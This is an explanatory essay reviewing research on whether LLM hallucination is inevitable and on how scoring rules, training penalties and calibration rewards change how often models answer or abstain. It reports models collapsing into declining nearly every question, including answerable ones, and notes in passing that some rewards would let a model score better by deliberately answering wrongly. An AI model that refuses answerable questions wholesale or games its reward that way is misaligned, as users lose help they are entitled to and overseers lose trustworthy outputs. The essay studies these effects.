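The best argument that hallucination is inevitable is that a useful model must go beyond what it has memorised, in a world where the future may not resemble the past. Bowen Xu (2025) makes this argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, and it doesn't need a specially constructed world. He rejects much of the diagonal argument, partly because it can count "I don't know" as wrong. He also notes that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so a model could in theory memorise them all.

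Users expect a model that has learned 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* to work out 1 × 2. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything outside its stored facts would work only as a database. But when a model generalises, no finite set of examples can guarantee that every new answer is right. Training a second model to detect errors doesn't remove this limit, because the detector also has to classify cases outside its training data.

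This is a good reason to expect some errors from any useful model, but a weaker reason to expect confident ones, because the model could label its guesses as guesses. Even then, some confident errors would probably remain. A perfectly calibrated model that gave unhedged answers only when it was 99% sure would still get one in 100 of them wrong. Hedging every answer would avoid these errors, but users could no longer tell from the hedges which answers to doubt.

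heise online's *OpenAI Paper* reported that hallucinations are apparently unavoidable, which is a fair summary of what OpenAI's paper proves about calibrated pretrained models. But OpenAI's summary of the paper lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, on the grounds that models can abstain when uncertain. It also argues that recognising that an answer is unknown can be easier than finding the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in that language, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

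OpenAI has an interest in presenting hallucination as fixable, but the mathematics supports its narrower claim that gaps in knowledge don't force a model to guess. Experiments are needed to show how well a model can recognise those gaps.

The best argument against drawing practical conclusions from the computability theorems is that they apply equally to models with very different error rates. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are computer programs, so for each there are worlds in which it fails infinitely often. The theorems therefore can't explain why o4-mini made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA.

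## What happens when uncertainty is rewarded

If scoring helps cause confident errors, changing the scoring should change how many a model makes. Some researchers have tried this by stating in the question how much a wrong answer is penalized, without retraining the model. Others have built the penalty into the training reward.

### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on the full SimpleQA set. In a line added to each question, they told the model how much credit "I don't know" would earn. By the break-even rule, credits of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. They ran four models with and without the safeguard described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

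The table gives the average score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Errors free, rule not stated | Errors free, rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
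| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column repeats the loss of accuracy described earlier. In the other three, the safeguard raised every score. The gains in the "errors free, rule stated" column came from a different safeguard, which picks the better of two answers. The researchers used it there because there is no reason to abstain when errors are free.

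Even without the safeguard, stating the scoring rule in the question changed how the models answered. Telling Grok 4 that errors would lose a point raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the safeguard alone did. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 that errors carried no penalty raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it must previously have withheld some answers it could have got right.

The models didn't adjust enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question. With the 3-point penalty, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

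The trial shows which version of a model would rank higher under each score. It involved no training, and it can't show whether developers would choose differently if leaderboards changed.

Other models have responded less to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for each wrong answer to maths, medical and science questions. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question. The contrast with SimpleQA may come from the type of question, since a model may detect a missing fact more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning.

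Models can also respond to a scoring rule without abstaining exactly when the points favor it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-5 mini one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. After each abstention, they asked for its best guess. Counting these guesses, the model had abstained on 48% of the questions it got wrong and 10% of those it got right.

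Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points left these figures almost unchanged, although answering then had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 99.4%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a much larger effect, and the model withheld 78% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. But a right answer still earned only one point, so the model would have scored highest by never answering.

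### More abstention without weighing the odds

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 60. If each error loses a point, it should answer the 40 and decline the 60, which gives about 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A model that declined 60 questions at random would get about 18 right and 22 wrong. If the confidence required to answer rose to 90%, a model that weighed its chances would decline every question, but the random one would still answer 40.

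In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) looked for this kind of response in 12 versions of small open models from three stages of post-training. Each of 500 trivia questions came with an instruction to abstain if the chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained.

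| Model | Rule only: 50% | 75% | 90% | With the extra line: 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 6% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 10% | 8% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the models also abstained slightly less when the threshold was stricter.

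Abstention had little room to rise above 93%. But it rose by at most 3.4 points even in four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions.

A model might decline almost every question because it gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. It would then be following the rule, but its estimates would be far too low. Moon recalibrated the models' own judgements of whether their answers were right, and used them to select 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold. The models answered 71% of those questions correctly.

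Without the extra line, some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed confidence estimate. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold shouldn't answer it at 90%, but contradictions of this kind affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst version.

In another test, the prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so the model only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46, but even its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold when the answers were its own.

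These are small models. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose, so they may do some of the weighing that the small models don't, though a high abstention rate alone isn't enough to establish this.

### Whether confidence affects the decision

A model can ignore the number in the prompt and still tend to decline to answer when it is least confident. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions as four-option multiple choice and recorded its confidence in each choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did.

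To test for cause and effect, the researchers found the direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases, then pushed the activity along it. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention, but the method made this result more likely. The researchers had sorted the cases by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, in which case pushing along it would change abstention almost by definition.

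GPT-4o also responded to a stated threshold, though too cautiously. At a threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident.

A model can also have a useful signal about whether a question is answerable and still lean towards answering when it should abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions, such as reading questions whose passage lacked the answer. Just before the first word of a reply, the models' balance between answering and abstaining separated the two kinds of question fairly well (average AUROC 0.81), but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

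Parts of the network that favoured answering acted early, and parts that favoured abstaining often acted too late to outweigh them. A small classifier trained on the activity of those parts chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. Models therefore make some confident errors despite containing information that could have prevented them, and a different training reward might teach them to use it.

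### Penalising errors in training

Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer differed between copies. The other settings were the same, except for small adjustments for the copy without a penalty.

| Penalty in training | Wrong answers | Declined, easy puzzles | Declined, hard puzzles |
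|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% | Over 95% |
| 20 | None | All | All |

This result is some of the most direct support for the incentive explanation, because the penalty was almost the only difference between the copies. At penalties up to 10, the models also declined mainly the puzzles they were likely to get wrong.

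Harder maths problems produced a less tidy result. The researchers trained the larger Qwen3.5 4B on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The one-point penalty removed almost half of the errors and reduced right answers by one per 100 questions. Raising the penalty from one point to ten removed another 3.5 errors per 100 questions but also removed about 25 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

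Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence using factual questions in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. In an early phase of the work, they trained three open models with either right-or-wrong rewards or rewards that penalised errors. They then tested the models on two sets of questions with a score that also penalised errors. The models trained with penalties scored higher in all six comparisons, but only one of them beat a policy of always abstaining.

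Training a model with a penalty doesn't necessarily teach it to adjust to the penalty stated in a prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single maths model with a different penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold in the prompt. The training examples used thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although it should answer more questions when the threshold is lower. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to at least 93%. After training on more thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended,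 but the added sentence still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

### Collapse into constant abstention

With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model declined everything, including puzzles that it could have solved. A short calculation shows why a model can get stuck there. Let *a* be the probability that it answers a question and *v* the average score for answering, with abstention worth zero. The average reward is *a* × *v*. If training adjusts the log-odds of answering, the push it gives is

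*a* × (1 − *a*) × *v*

When *a* is close to zero, the push is too, even if *v* is positive and the model should answer. In practice, training compares a few sampled replies to each question. If they are all "I don't know", they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

The KL term, which normally pulls a model back towards its starting point, doesn't help, because its effect on the log-odds is also multiplied by *a* × (1 − *a*) and so fades at the same time.

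*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in a language model. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering had fallen sharply on questions it could answer well when forced to. The gradient from the reward was then exactly zero, and the gradient from the KL term was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The collapse didn't happen when the researchers removed the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong. The penalties on those questions had taught the model to decline them, and it had generalized to declining questions it could answer.

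A model that declines too often can recover if it still answers occasionally. Mohamadi and colleagues' model with the ten-point penalty declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only about 10% by step 300. The few puzzles it answered probably produced enough correct answers for training to reinforce.

A model that never abstains has the opposite problem. Terven and colleagues subtract a penalty for every answer and add a point if it is right. If all the sampled replies are answers, a higher penalty lowers their rewards equally, so it doesn't teach the model to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which gave "I don't know" an adjustable reward, also cites limited exploration in open-ended tasks. Developers may therefore need to teach a model to abstain sometimes before they can use a penalty to teach it when to abstain.

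### Rewarding an honest probability

Developers can instead let the model answer every question and reward it for stating an accurate probability. This requires a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to someone who reports their true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

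Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = result − (*q* − result)²

Here *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The average reward is therefore

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

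The last term is zero when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right, and lowers the reward otherwise. The average reward is therefore highest when the model states *p*. That reward is *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the reward averages 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%.

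The reward for correctness is essential because the Brier score alone would penalize an honest "50%" by 0.25 on average but would not penalize a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is also proper, would make the average reward for an honest answer *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). This is negative whenever *p* is below about 65%, so a model would again do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The danger may be mostly theoretical. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Damani and colleagues tried rewards that models could exploit in this way but showed no concrete evidence that models did so on practical datasets.

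The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would often lack information. The table also gives average results on six tests not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
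|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved calibration on the task it trained, where accuracy rose sharply, but worsened it on other tasks. The Brier reward improved calibration on both, with almost no loss of accuracy, and made confidence more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty cut its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the Brier reward. The Brier-trained model's calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large.

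*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

Under this reward, a model always gains by guessing, because *p*² is never negative. A wrong guess is still a confident error unless the user sees the low confidence attached to it or the product withholds answers below some confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their abstention-trained models on MATH with a model that was trained with this kind of reward and given such a threshold. Their models scored better when errors were penalized and about the same when they were not.

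### Leaving the decision to a separate check

Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared two such filters for Qwen3 14B, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. One used the model's own judgement of each answer, corrected on 500 sample questions, and the other was a copy of the model trained to recognise right answers.

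On TriviaQA, the filter based on the model's own judgement showed answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained filter showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, even the trained filter scored worse than never answering.

Moon found the same weakness in a filter calibrated on TriviaQA, which scored lower on PopQA at the 75% threshold than always abstaining would have. Chatbot users ask about far more subjects than either test covers, so developers would need to check such a filter on the kinds of questions their users ask.

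### What abstaining costs

Abstaining always risks withholding a correct answer. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 63.7% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions right and 36.3% wrong. With it, the model got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the rest. It would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right, not much less than the 69% it got right among those it answered. If a correct answer earned one point and an abstention none, abstaining this often raised the score only if each error lost more than about 1.5 points.

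The prompt was partly to blame. It urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

Zong and colleagues measured the same loss on PopQA by asking for a best guess after every abstention. They compared two prompts. The first was a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The second, their own I-CALM, included a request for a confidence score, the payoffs, and principles such as making no assumptions without evidence.

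| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70% | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 50% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 99% |
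| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 69% | 20% |

The simple instruction made Llama useless and made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its right answers. The I-CALM prompt kept far more right answers, but over a third of the answers GPT-5 mini still gave were wrong. Which prompt is better for GPT-5 mini depends on how harmful an error is.

Developers also have a commercial reason to worry about abstention, because people may leave an assistant that keeps saying "I don't know", especially if a rival product answers everything. None of these experiments followed users over time, so they can't show how many would leave or whether fewer errors would bring some of them back.

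How often a model abstains also depends on the questions. GPT-5-mini declined most questions on SimpleQA, which is full of obscure facts. A model would have less reason to abstain on everyday questions.

An assistant that can't answer a question reliably could also pass it on, for example to a search tool or another model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH with four models trained with different penalties. The most cautious model tried each problem first, and when a model abstained, the problem went to a less cautious one. The chain got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, using about 1.5 models per problem. It got nearly as many right as the model trained without a penalty, with about 40% fewer errors. But the model trained with a one-point penalty did almost as well alone, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong.
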